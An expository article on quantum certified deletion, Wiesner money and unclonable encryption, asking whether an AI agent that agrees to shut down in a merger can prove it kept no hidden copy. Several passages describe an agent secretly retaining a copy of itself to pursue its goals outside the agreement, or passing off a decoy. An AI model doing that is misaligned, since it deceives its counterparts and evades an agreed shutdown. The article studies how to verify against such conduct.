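# Quantum certified deletion and unclonable cryptography as proof that an agent kept no copies

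## Why ordinary data cannot prove it was deleted, and what quantum states change

Unclonable cryptography is a branch of quantum cryptography whose security relies on the physical fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Stephen Wiesner started the field in a manuscript from about 1969, which described banknotes that no forger could duplicate. Cryptographers have since added ciphertexts whose deletion the recipient can prove (certified deletion), ciphertexts that two readers cannot both decrypt (unclonable encryption) and programs that a user can run but not duplicate (copy-protection). These tools all concern what a person can still have after claiming to have given it up, so they bear on whether a software agent, in particular an AI system, that has agreed to shut down for good can prove that it kept no copy of itself.

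### Two agents that merge and shut down

The question arises from Dai (2008), *trade or merge?*, a message to an online discussion list that compared two AIs that want to work together with two companies. Companies that trade bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of those costs but have higher agency costs, which are the costs of keeping managers and staff working for the owners. Dai argued that AIs could merge without the higher agency costs by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each original would only need to check, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal, which Dai thought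 much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

In 2009 Dai developed the idea as "secure joint construction", building on a proposal by Tim Freeman. Freeman's scheme lets one AI, A, prove to another, B, which source code it runs. A and B jointly monitor the manufacture of a new machine that runs that code, and A then transfers its resources to the machine and shuts down. Dai had B transfer its resources and shut down too, so that a single machine running a program they both agreed on replaces them. He also proposed programming the machine to act exactly as A would if B withholds its resources at the last moment, and exactly as B would if A does, so that neither loses by going first.

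That protects the resources, but it doesn't rule out copies. Shutting down stops only one running process. If A is ordinary data, a duplicate of A can sit on a storage device that B has never seen, and B learns nothing about the duplicate by watching a different machine being built.

How much this matters depends on what the duplicate could do. A stored copy with no hardware or money is a weak opponent, and if A really transferred everything, the copy has nothing to run on. But "everything" includes the storage device, so assuming that A gave up all its assets already assumes that A kept no copy. A copy is also far easier to hide than a factory. If the copy ever gets access to a computer, it can pursue A's original goals without being bound by any agreement, while the merged AI is already giving those goals the share that B conceded in exchange for A's disappearance.

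### Why no classical certificate can prove deletion

Suppose a verifier wants proof that a holder, the party that stores or runs the agent, has deleted some data *d*. The two follow an agreed procedure in which the verifier sends questions, perhaps over many rounds, and the holder computes answers from *d*, then erases *d* at the end.

Suppose a holder first copies *d* to a second disk and then follows the whole procedure on the original, including the final erasure. The verifier receives the same messages, with the same probabilities, as from an honest holder, so it accepts just as often, even though the copy is still on the second disk. The holder could have made that copy years before anyone proposed the procedure. This argument holds whatever the verifier asks and however much computing power either side has, so no cleverer certificate can solve this problem.

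Cryptographers faced the same problem with encrypted messages. A deletion certificate for an ordinary ciphertext shows at most that the recipient deleted one copy, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out. The recipient may have kept another to decrypt if the key leaks. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compared this with a locked safe. Someone who returns a safe unopened, without ever having had the key, can no longer read what is inside, whereas someone who returns a digital file can keep a copy and read it once they get the key.

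Physical supervision is the only way to prove that ordinary data was deleted. A verifier who knew the size of every memory the holder could have written to might fill all of it with fresh random data and demand that data back, which would leave no room for *d*. But if an agent has ever been connected to a network, it is hard to see how anyone could identify all of those memories.

### Four conditions inside "kept no copies"

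An encrypted message is an easier case than an agent. The sender chose the message, it never changes, and the recipient has not yet read it. An agent has been running, often on hardware that belongs to the party that now has to give it up, and other people have watched it work. For an agent, "no copies remain" bundles together four separate conditions:

- (a) What the holder surrendered is the agent that was running. A holder could otherwise destroy a decoy, with a perfectly valid certificate.
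- (b) Nobody made a second working state from the surrendered one.
- (c) No recipe and no earlier ordinary copy survives. A recipe is any record from which someone could prepare the agent afresh, such as a backup from before the agent took its protected form.
- (d) Nobody used the agent's behaviour to make a different program that does the same job.

Here, a hidden copy means anything a party secretly keeps that would let the agent, or a working equivalent, run again. A failure of any of the four can lead to one.

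With ordinary data there is little point in separating (b) from (c), because anyone who can read a file can write it out again. But someone can hold a quantum state, and even use it, without having a recipe for making another. The quantum tools use this difference to address (b). The laws of physics do not by themselves settle whether the holder handed over the right thing, whether a recipe exists somewhere else, or whether somebody has trained an imitation.

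### Qubits and the disturbance that measurement causes

A qubit is the unit of quantum information. It can be the polarisation of a photon or the spin of an electron, and measuring it gives one of two results. The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ correspond to the ordinary bit values. A general qubit state is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and a measurement that distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩ returns 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|².

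That measurement uses the *computational basis*. A second one uses the *Hadamard basis* and distinguishes two other states:

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

The computational and Hadamard bases are incompatible. Measuring a qubit in state |0⟩ in the computational basis always gives 0 and leaves the qubit unchanged. Measuring it in the Hadamard basis instead gives + or − with equal probability and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state. A later computational measurement then gives 0 or 1 at random, so the original 0 is lost. Wootters and Zurek (2025), in *The no-cloning theorem*, describe the recipient's position as a catch-22, because measuring in the wrong basis erases the message, but the recipient needs to know the message to pick the right basis.

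Anyone can hide a string of bits by encoding each one in a qubit using a randomly chosen basis. Qubits prepared this way are called BB84 states, after the key-distribution scheme that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard devised in 1984. Someone who has the list of bases can read the whole string without error or damage, but someone who has to guess will choose the wrong basis about half the time, and each wrong choice gives a random result and destroys the bit stored there.

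### The no-cloning theorem

Disturbance alone would not stop a holder who could copy the qubits and experiment on the copies. The no-cloning theorem rules out such copying, and it has two short proofs.

The first uses the fact that quantum evolution is linear: a machine that acts on a combination of two states must put out the same combination of the two outputs. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Linearity then fixes what it does to |+⟩:

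|+⟩ → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two genuine copies of |+⟩ would be

|+⟩|+⟩ = ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩),

which is a different state. The difference shows up in the laboratory. Two real copies of |+⟩, measured in the computational basis, disagree half the time, while the two outputs of the machine never disagree. A device that copies one basis correctly must therefore fail on the other.

The second proof shows which states a machine can copy. Quantum evolution preserves the *overlap* ⟨φ|ψ⟩ of any two states, a number that is 0 when a measurement can tell them apart perfectly and 1 when they are identical. A copier turns φ into φφ and ψ into ψψ, and the overlap of two such pairs is the square of the original overlap. So the machine can work for both states only if

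⟨φ|ψ⟩ = ⟨φ|ψ⟩²,

which leaves 0 and 1 as the only possibilities. The overlap of |0⟩ and |+⟩ is 1/√2, and its square is ½, so no machine copies both. Letting the machine keep some leftover state that depends on its input does not help, because the leftovers can only shrink the right-hand side further.

The no-cloning theorem allows ordinary data to be copied, because its possible states all belong to one known basis. Any two different states then have an overlap of 0, so a copier exists. The textbook chapter *Quantum money* gives the example of a deliberately bad banknote whose qubits spell out its serial number in the computational basis. Anyone can read the number and prepare as many identical notes as they like. The theorem protects a state only from people who lack its description, and the party that prepared the state normally has one.

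The no-cloning theorem is narrower than a security guarantee. It rules out a machine that copies every state perfectly, but not one that copies 99% of the qubits, or all of them 99% of the time. Stronger results limit some kinds of imperfect copying. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (Sattath, 2022) cites a theorem of Werner's about states of n qubits drawn uniformly at random. Even if a forger starts with polynomially many copies in n and tries to make only one more, the result's likeness to the real thing is exponentially small.

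In 2000 Arun Pati and Samuel Braunstein proved the *no-deleting theorem*, which concerns a different task from certified deletion despite the similar name. They showed that no machine can turn one of two identical copies of an unknown state into a blank while keeping the other. This task is the reverse of copying, and Wootters and Zurek derive the restriction from the same equation that rules out copying, since the reverse process also preserves overlaps between states.

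Despite its name, the no-deleting theorem does not rule out certified deletion. A holder can always get rid of an unknown quantum state by measuring it in the wrong basis, or by swapping it for a fresh qubit and throwing the old one away. But swapping only moves the state somewhere else, and a holder who controls that place still has it. A convincing deletion procedure must therefore require the holder to supply something, such as a list of measurement results, that he could not produce while keeping the state readable.

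### Wiesner's quantum money

Wiesner's banknotes were the first application, and they show how the qualitative theorem can be made quantitative. The bank gives each note a serial number and n qubits, each in a state chosen at random from |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩, and records the choices in a secret ledger. In Sattath's example, note number 9 carries the five qubits |1⟩, |−⟩, |+⟩, |−⟩, |0⟩. To check a note, the bank looks up the serial number, measures each qubit in its recorded basis, and rejects the note if any result is wrong.

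Suppose a forger has one note and wants two that both pass. The simplest attack is to measure each qubit in the computational basis and prepare two new qubits in the state measured. Half the time, the bank used that basis, and both new qubits are correct. The other half, each new qubit passes with probability ½, so both pass with probability ¼. The chance that both pass is therefore ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8 per qubit. (A single resent qubit passes with probability 3/4, which people can easily mistake for the chance that both pass.) The forum question *rigorous security proof for wiesners quantum money* describes a second strategy, measuring in a basis halfway between the bank's two, which also succeeds with probability (5/8)ⁿ for n qubits. The person who posted it guessed that this might be the best possible.

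That guess was too low. In *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money*, Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012) proved that the best forger succeeds with probability exactly (3/4)ⁿ. Their optimal attack feeds each qubit into an imperfect copying machine that copies all four states equally well, rather than measuring the qubit to find out its state. Given |0⟩, for example, the machine outputs a pair that the bank would read as 00 with probability 3/4, and as 01, 10 or 11 with probability 1/12 each.

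To show that no forging method does better than this machine, they wrote the forger's task as a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem. Each such program has a paired problem, called its dual, and any solution of the dual gives an upper limit on the forger's chance of success. For one qubit they found a dual solution with value 3/4, which the machine achieves, so 3/4 is the maximum. They then showed that a forger gains nothing by attacking several qubits jointly, so the maximum for a note of n qubits is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 3 chances in 10 trillion at 100 qubits.

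Adding two more states per qubit lowers the odds of a successful copy to (2/3)ⁿ. No design brings them to zero, because a known copying machine succeeds with probability at least 2/(d + 1) on any note that uses a d-dimensional quantum system (d is 2ⁿ for n qubits). Condition (b) is therefore always probabilistic, though a modest number of qubits makes the guarantee extremely strong.

The result of Molina and colleagues covers one forger, one note and no help from the bank. The last restriction matters because *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* (Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues, 2014) shows how to break the scheme when the bank returns valid notes after checking them, even if it destroys every invalid one.

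Podder's guest lecture, *Lecture 8, Thurs Feb 9*, describes one version of the attack. The forger prepares a helper qubit in |0⟩, turns it by a tiny angle towards |1⟩, and links it to one qubit of the note with a gate that flips the note's qubit if the helper is |1⟩. He then submits the note to the bank. If the note's qubit was |0⟩, a flip would be an error, so the bank almost always measures no flip, which resets the helper to |0⟩. If the note's qubit was |+⟩, flipping it changes nothing, because |+⟩ is symmetric between 0 and 1. The bank's check then does not affect the helper, and over many rounds the small turns add up until the helper reaches |1⟩. The forger finally measures the helper to learn whether the hidden state was |+⟩, and similar procedures identify the other three states. The risk of discovery in each round falls with the square of the angle, so the forger can make the total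 risk as small as he likes by using smaller turns over more rounds.

The bank can prevent this attack by issuing a new note after each check. According to earlier work that Molina and colleagues cite, the attack relies on the bank returning the note's state; an answer of "valid" or "invalid" alone is not enough. A verifier who inspects an agent held in such states and then lets it resume would face the same danger, because each inspection could help the holder learn the states' secret description.

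Molina and colleagues also analysed a variant that needs no quantum link to the bank. The bank sends a random list of bases over an ordinary line, and the user measures the qubits in those bases and reports the results. The bank checks the results at the positions where its list matches the ledger. A cheat who tries to pass two such checks with one note succeeds with probability (3/4 + √2/8)ⁿ, or about 0.927ⁿ, so a note needs about 380 qubits to be as secure as one with 100 in the original scheme. Passing the check uses up the note, so the ordinary string of bits the user sent is in effect evidence that he no longer has a spendable quantum state, which no string of bits could provide for a file.

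### What kind of proof stands behind a claim

The (3/4)ⁿ limit is *unconditional*, meaning that it follows from quantum mechanics alone and holds against a forger with unlimited computing power. Broadbent and Islam proved their certified-deletion scheme secure in the same sense. Much of unclonable cryptography cannot meet this standard, and quantum money illustrates why. Only the bank can check Wiesner's notes, because only the bank has the ledger. If anyone could check a note by running a public procedure, a forger with unlimited computing power could try one quantum state after another until the procedure accepted, as Podder's lecture explains. Public checking therefore always needs a *computational* assumption, a claim that some problem is too hard for any realistic computer, including a quantum one.

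Computational proofs come in two strengths. A proof in the *oracle model* treats some component of the scheme as an idealised black box, which anyone can send inputs to and read outputs from, but nobody can look inside. A proof in the *plain model* applies to real programs whose code the attacker has, under stated assumptions.

Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano's design for publicly checkable money shows that a security proof for black-box tests may not hold once the tests are published as code. Their banknote is a *subspace state*, an equal superposition of all the strings in a secret set S. S is a set of n-bit strings that is closed under bitwise addition and has dimension n/2. A user checks a note with two membership tests, one for S and one for its orthogonal complement S⊥, the strings that have an even number of 1s in common with every member of S. If both tests are black boxes, anyone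 can verify a note and no efficient forger can copy one. But a real bank has to publish the tests as code, and other researchers broke Aaronson and Christiano's proposed way of doing so, as Sattath recounts. The black-box proof was still correct, but it did not apply to the published code. Mark Zhandry later repaired the scheme by scrambling the tests with a stronger tool, indistinguishability obfuscation.

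Two assumptions are common in plain-model results. One is that *learning with errors* is hard. This is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many sums of them, each slightly altered by random noise. School algebra would solve it without the noise, but nobody knows an efficient method for the noisy version, even on a quantum computer. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) adds certified deletion to a wide range of encryption schemes using only this assumption.

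*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, scrambles programs so that, given two programs of equal size and identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. It can be used to build much of cryptography, but Sattath noted in 2022 that no version known to resist quantum computers rested on standard assumptions.

A deletion result based on learning with errors therefore rests on a safer assumption than one that needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Proofs from iO and proofs in the oracle model are harder to rank against each other, since iO needs an obfuscator that may not exist in the required form and the oracle model needs an oracle that nobody can build. Cryptographers have also used quantum subspace states to encode whole programs, and the security proofs for those schemes often have to use either iO or an oracle.

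## Certified deletion as proof that an encrypted message is gone

Measuring a qubit in the wrong basis destroys the bit it carries, and certified deletion uses this effect to prove that a message is gone. The maker encrypts a message into a quantum state and gives the state to a holder who does not have the key. If the maker later wants the message deleted, the holder measures the state in a prescribed way and sends back the results, an ordinary bit string called the *deletion certificate*. Even if the maker publishes the key after accepting the certificate, the holder learns nothing about the message. In the basic version, the maker is also the verifier, because checking the certificate requires her secret record of the state.

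The scheme of Broadbent and Islam had two forerunners. In 2014 Dominique Unruh showed how a recipient can provably return a quantum ciphertext, but only by sending back the quantum state. In 2018 Honghao Fu and Carl Miller showed that a recipient can use ordinary messages to prove that a single encrypted bit has been deleted.

### The security game

Broadbent and Islam define security through a game between the maker and an adversary who plays the holder.

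1. The holder chooses a message. The maker encrypts either that message or a string of zeros of the same length under a fresh key, without telling him which.
2. The holder receives the quantum ciphertext, does anything he likes with it, and returns a string that he claims is a deletion certificate.
3. The maker checks the certificate. The holder then receives the key and outputs 1 if he thinks she encrypted his message and 0 if he thinks she encrypted zeros.

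Suppose the maker encrypts the message, and let p₁ be the probability that she accepts the certificate *and* the holder outputs 1. Let p₀ be the same probability when she encrypts zeros instead. The scheme is secure if the gap |p₁ − p₀| is *negligible* for every holder, even one with unlimited computing power. Negligible means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial as the maker increases the scheme's security setting.

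The guarantee limits how often a holder can both pass the check and keep the message. It counts all runs, not just those in which the verifier accepts, because a holder can always keep the ciphertext and send an invented certificate. Very occasionally the invented certificate will be right by luck, and the holder can then read the whole message once he has the key. A definition restricted to accepted runs would therefore count every scheme as broken. The guarantee doesn't help a verifier who was already certain that the holder would cheat, since she would conclude from a valid certificate only that he had been extraordinarily lucky.

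The sender must also withhold the key until the holder has returned the certificate. Broadbent and Islam point out that a holder with both the ciphertext and the key can extract the message without disturbing the ciphertext. He can then delete the ciphertext honestly and produce a valid certificate, even though he still knows the message. This restriction matters little in the case they had in mind, a server that stores files it is not supposed to read, but it matters a great deal for agents.

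### Masks and traps

*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) gives the simplest version of the construction, which encrypts one bit at a time. The maker prepares a row of BB84 states, choosing each bit and each basis at random. The message is masked with the XOR of the bits in the computational-basis qubits, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The Hadamard-basis qubits serve only to catch a holder who measures in the wrong basis.

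Here is an example with eight qubits, four of them traps.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | comp. | Had. | Had. | comp. | Had. | comp. | comp. | Had. |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result if measured in the Hadamard basis | random | 0 | 1 | random | 0 | random | random | 1 |
| Result if measured in the computational basis | 1 | random | random | 1 | random | 0 | 1 | random |

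The mask is the XOR of the bits at positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, which is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. If the message bit is 1, the masked bit is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The maker sends the holder the eight qubits and an ordinary ciphertext that contains the masked bit and the list of bases. Someone with the key decrypts the ordinary ciphertext, learns which positions to measure in the computational basis, computes the mask from the results and removes it.

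To delete the message, the holder measures all eight qubits in the Hadamard basis and reports the results, without needing to know which ones are traps. The maker ignores positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 and checks that positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 read 0, 1, 0, 1. An honest holder always passes, and his measurement replaces the four mask bits with random results, so the key no longer helps him decrypt the message.

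A cheat who measures every qubit in the computational basis learns all four mask bits, although he cannot yet tell which of his results they are. His results at the four traps are random, so he has to guess those bits and passes with probability (½)⁴ = 1/16. With 128 traps, the probability falls to 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

Broadbent and Islam's original scheme encrypts a message of many bits and works with imperfect equipment. The maker hashes the computational-basis bits down to a mask as long as the message. She adds a second random mask for ordinary secrecy, and encrypted error-correction data so that a legitimate reader can repair misread bits. She accepts a certificate if fewer than a set fraction of the traps are wrong.

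The proof rests on an uncertainty relation. For a set of qubits, the holder's uncertainty about the computational-basis bits, plus the number of bits he would need to correct his Hadamard-basis results, is at least the number of qubits. If his Hadamard-basis results are nearly all correct, he needs almost no correction bits, so he must be almost completely ignorant of the computational-basis bits. The hash function then removes his remaining partial knowledge.

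By a rough calculation from their formula, a scheme with 20,000 mask qubits and 20,000 traps that tolerates 5% wrong traps can encrypt a message of about 7,500 bits (just under a kilobyte) and limit the cheat's advantage to less than 10⁻⁴². The secret key must be longer than the message and can be used only once.

### Why partial cheating fails

In the eight-qubit example, a cheat does no better by reading only some of the qubits. Suppose he reads seven in the computational basis and measures the last one honestly. Half the time the honest measurement hits a mask qubit and ruins the mask. Otherwise it hits a trap, leaving him three trap results to guess, so he passes and learns the message with probability ½ × ⅛ = 1/16, the same as if he had read all eight. Reading six succeeds with probability 3/56, reading five with 1/28, and reading four with 1/70. Partial reading doesn't help because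 the mask is the XOR of the mask bits, so someone who knows all but one of them knows nothing about the mask.

He could instead measure every qubit in a basis halfway between the two. Each result then matches the encoded bit about 85% of the time, whichever basis the maker used. In the example, all four traps come out right with probability 0.53, and his guess at the mask is right with probability 0.625. Eight qubits are therefore far too few for real security, and the 1/16 figure applies only to a cheat who reads everything. With 128 traps and 128 mask qubits, the halfway measurement passes less than twice in a billion tries, and the probability that his guess is right exceeds one half by only about 2⁻⁶⁵.

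A cheat with a quantum computer has more options. For example, he could entangle the qubits with his own quantum memory and wait until he receives the key to decide what to measure. Bartusek and Khurana's proof covers every such strategy.

*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circularity that Bartusek and Khurana first had to avoid in their proof. The masked bit depends on the list of bases. Showing that the mask looks random requires the list to be secret, but to show that the list is secret, it would help to know already that the mask looks random. Bartusek and Khurana replace the masked bit with a coin toss and discard the run afterwards if the toss turns out to be wrong. The toss is right half the time, so this weakens the final bound by at most a factor of two.

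The next step is to imagine that the maker prepares pairs of entangled qubits, sends the holder one from each pair and keeps the other. When the maker measures her half in some basis, his half takes on a random state from the same basis. He cannot distinguish this from receiving BB84 states directly. She can therefore delay her measurements until he has sent the certificate, so nothing he has received by then depends on the message.

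The traps now serve as a random sample. If the ordinary ciphertext contained only zeros instead of the list of bases, the maker could choose the trap positions after seeing the certificate. A certificate that agreed with her qubits at every trap would then almost certainly agree at most of the other positions too, if she measured those in the Hadamard basis. The real ciphertext does contain the list, but the maker could carry out this comparison efficiently, so if its outcome depended on the ciphertext's contents, she could use it to break the ordinary encryption.

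In the last step, the maker measures her mask qubits in the computational basis and takes the XOR of the results. Before the measurement, the qubits are in a combination of Hadamard-basis strings, each of which disagrees with the certificate in fewer than half its positions. The XOR could be biased towards 0 or 1 only if this combination overlapped with the one produced by flipping every Hadamard bit. Each flipped string disagrees with the certificate in more than half its positions, so the two cannot overlap. The XOR is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of everything the holder has kept, and it hides the message from him completely.

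The bound in this proof is much weaker than 2⁻¹²⁸. For a row of λ qubits, about half of them traps, Bartusek and Khurana prove that the chance of the sample misleading the maker is at most 4e^(−λ/128). For 256 qubits this is 0.54, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing this term to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes about 11,500 qubits for one bit of message, and a later step in the proof takes a square root, which roughly doubles the number of qubits needed. No known attack comes near these limits, so the large numbers are probably due more to a convenient proof method than to a real weakness, but a verifier who wants a proven guarantee would still need that many qubits.

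### Security that outlasts the encryption

Broadbent and Islam's scheme is secure throughout against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the maker must share a fresh secret key with each intended reader. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, and only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break public-key encryption by working out the secret key from the published one.

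Certified everlasting security is the strongest guarantee that remains possible. The message is safe only from realistic computers until the holder produces a valid certificate, after which even unlimited computing power cannot recover it. The proof works because the encryption only has to hide the list of bases while the holder is deciding what to measure. Someone who breaks the encryption ten years later finds only the bases for qubits that no longer carry the mask. Earlier definitions for public-key schemes gave the holder the secret key after deletion but still assumed that his computing power was limited. Bartusek and Khurana regard those definitions as protection against a leaked key and show that the everlasting guarantee implies them.

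The construction also extends easily to other kinds of encryption, because the ordinary ciphertext can use any scheme that hides its contents from quantum computers. Bartusek and Khurana obtain certified deletion for public-key encryption, attribute-based encryption (where only users with certain attributes can decrypt), and timed-release encryption (which anyone can open after enough computing time).

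They apply the same method to commitments, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. A sender commits to a value that the receiver cannot yet see and that the sender can no longer change. No commitment can achieve both properties against unlimited computing power, even with quantum communication. With certified deletion, the sender can never change the value, and once the receiver deletes the commitment, he can never see it.

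Commitments can in turn be used to build *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs* (Pappu, 2025) constructs a version in which the prover sends a single quantum message, assuming that learning with errors is hard. The recipient checks the proof, which barely disturbs it, and then deletes it. He remains convinced but gives up any chance of extracting the prover's secret later. Being able to use the quantum state before deleting it is an advantage here.

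### Letting anyone check the certificate

In the constructions so far, only someone who knows the traps can check a certificate. The maker cannot publish the traps in advance, because a holder who knew where they were would measure those qubits in the Hadamard basis and read the rest. If two parties agree that a third should delete something, one of them must take the other's word that the certificate was valid.

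Cryptographers have found several ways to let anyone verify a deletion certificate. One is to attach digital signatures to the BB84 states. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) uses this method in a system where users generate their own keys and register only the public halves. The system therefore has no central authority that issues everyone's keys and could decrypt everything. One of the paper's four schemes combines public verification with everlasting security.

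A different design, which *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* adopts from earlier work, swaps the roles of the two bases. It uses a function *f* that gives the same output *y* for exactly two inputs, (0, x₀) and (1, x₁). Finding both inputs is hard without a secret trapdoor. Leaving out a constant factor, the holder has the state

|0, x₀⟩ + (−1)ᵖ |1, x₁⟩,

and the bit *p*, which appears only in the sign between the two halves, masks the message. A Hadamard measurement gives a string from which the owner of the trapdoor can calculate *p*. To delete, the holder measures in the computational basis. He gets one of the two inputs at random, the sign disappears, and the input he found is the certificate. Anyone can put it into *f* and check that the output is *y*.

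### Cheaper deletion and ordinary communication

The one-bit construction needs many qubits for long messages. Until recently, every scheme with certified everlasting security in the plain model needed a number of qubits proportional to the security parameter λ for each bit of message. At a typical λ of 128, a million-bit message would take roughly a hundred million qubits. The obstacle was a step in the security proof that replaces the masked bit with a coin toss. Extending this step to an n-bit message would require guessing all n bits at once, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

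In October 2026 Chung and colleagues removed this obstacle. They guess one position of the message at a time and show that the mask at that position stays random even though the holder sees the masked values at all the others. They also replace the XOR with a matrix that extracts many random symbols from the same row of quantum systems. For messages much longer than λ, the number of message bits per qubit can come as close to 1 as the maker likes, so the million-bit message would need only slightly more than a million qubits. A related construction from coset states, which also covers leased software, achieves one bit per four qubits. Neither result needs assumptions beyond those of the schemes it improves. For the encryption and commitment schemes, public checking at a constant rate also requires the assumption that it is hard to solve the *short integer solution* problem, a standard problem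 about finding small whole-number solutions to a system of equations.

The maker has also needed quantum equipment, if only to prepare and send single qubits. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, from September 2026, lets a client with an ordinary computer upload the message over an ordinary connection, assuming only that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers. The server prepares the state itself. The client sends it two functions of the kind described above and keeps their trapdoors. The server evaluates both on a superposition of inputs and measures the outputs, which leaves an entangled pair of matching inputs for each function. It then uses a recent technique to prove that it knows such inputs while leaving the state intact. Finally, it measures the second function's inputs in the Hadamard basis, which puts a sign on the remaining state that the client can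 calculate with her trapdoor but the server cannot.

The client gives up everlasting security for this convenience, and probably has to. She and the server exchange ordinary data, which the server can keep for ever and which fully determines the state it prepared. With unlimited computing power, someone could work backwards from that data to the sign and then to the message, whatever happened to the quantum state. The scheme does guarantee that after a valid deletion, no efficient quantum computer can recover the message, even with the decryption key.

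The scheme also supports a *proof of no intrusion*, in which the server shows that it could still produce a valid certificate, without producing one. This is evidence that nobody else has taken enough of the ciphertext to decrypt it, and the ciphertext survives the check. The client can also retrieve the message and have the server lose it in the same procedure, so she can get her data back and still protect it from a future key leak.

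A third result, *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, January 2026), reduces the assumptions instead. It replaces the public key with correlated random strings that the sender and the intended reader received beforehand. An eavesdropper may know part of these strings. The two parties use them to agree on a key, which then encrypts a message of any length in a form that supports certified deletion. One version is secure against unlimited computing power both before and after deletion. The other needs shorter keys and uses the standard cipher AES, so its secrecy is computational before deletion and unconditional afterwards. This second version assumes that quantum computers cannot break AES before the holder deletes, although the paper describes its approach as avoiding hardness assumptions. Both versions require someone to distribute the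 correlated strings in advance, which is a burden for parties who have never dealt with each other.

### Stored agents and running agents

An agent's code and memory are data, so a company can encrypt them like any other message. Suppose the company stores an encrypted backup of an agent at a data centre, keeps the key to itself, and later agrees with a rival to retire the agent. The data centre deletes the backup and publishes a certificate, which the rival can check if the scheme allows public verification. After that, neither the data centre nor anyone it passed the ciphertext to can restore the agent from that backup, even if the key leaks. The certificate shows, for this one ciphertext, that nobody made a second working state from the surrendered one, which is condition (b).

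The rival still has to take conditions (a) and (c) on trust. The company prepared the state and could have encrypted random noise, and it may still have the original unencrypted file. Certified deletion protects whoever prepared the state from a dishonest holder, so it doesn't address the rival's worry that the company itself is dishonest.

A running agent is a harder case because the holder has to decrypt it to run it in the ordinary way, and the security game does not cover a holder who has had the key. In the eight-qubit example, a holder with the list of bases measures positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 in the computational basis and learns the mask. He measures positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the Hadamard basis and gets the correct trap values. He then fills in the other four places of the certificate with random bits, and the maker accepts it every time, even though he has learned the mask. Dey and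 Safavi-Naini describe certified deletion as allowing the holder to delete or decrypt, but not both. That is true only if he does not get the key until after he has deleted.

The same problem rules out the most direct use of certified deletion in Dai's merger. An agent that wants to prove it is gone could encrypt itself, hand over the ciphertext and ask the other side for a certificate that it had deleted the ciphertext. But the agent was running before it encrypted itself, so its code had existed in readable form on hardware it controlled. The certificate would show only that the other side had not kept the ciphertext.

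*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without reading it, producing an encrypted answer that only the owner of the key can read. Bartusek and Khurana combine it with certified deletion. The server performs the calculation on the quantum ciphertext without measuring anything and sends the encrypted answer to the client. The client reads the answer without disturbing the quantum state, then returns the state to the server. The server runs the calculation in reverse to recover the original ciphertext and deletes it as before.

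The server cannot keep an ordinary encrypted copy of the data from halfway through the calculation, to break its encryption later, and still produce a valid certificate. It would have to measure the state to get such a copy, and it could then no longer reverse the calculation, which it must do to produce the certificate.

In principle, the encrypted data could be an agent, which the server could run and later prove it had not kept. Bartusek and Khurana's guarantee applies only if the server follows the procedure during the computation, though the server can do anything afterwards. Later constructions from coset states also address servers that cheat during the computation. In either case, the server would have to perform every step of the agent's work as a reversible quantum computation on encrypted data. The client still has the key and reads all the agent's answers.

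## Unclonable encryption and ciphertexts that cannot serve two readers

*Unclonable encryption* guarantees that nobody can turn one quantum ciphertext into two that both decrypt. Unlike in certified deletion, the holder doesn't have to prove that he has lost something, and he sends nothing back. The maker can release the key knowing that at most one person will be able to read the message, whatever the holder did to the ciphertext. Daniel Gottesman started this line of research in 2003, and Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord gave it its modern definition in 2020.

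### The cloning game

Broadbent and Lord define unclonable encryption using a game between the maker and three cheating players: a dishonest holder, called the pirate, and two readers, Bob and Charlie.

1. The maker encrypts a message under a random key and gives the pirate the ciphertext without the key.
2. The pirate does anything he likes to the ciphertext and passes one quantum system to Bob and another to Charlie. The two systems may be entangled.
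3. From then on, Bob and Charlie cannot communicate. Each receives the key and names a message.
4. The cheats win only if both readers name the right message.

The game bans communication between the two readers because one who had decrypted the message could otherwise tell the other what it says. The security guarantee therefore covers the ciphertext only until somebody decrypts it, since the decrypted message is ordinary data that anyone can copy. The pirate must also act before he has the key, because with it he could decrypt the message and encrypt it again twice. Certified deletion places the same restriction on the holder.

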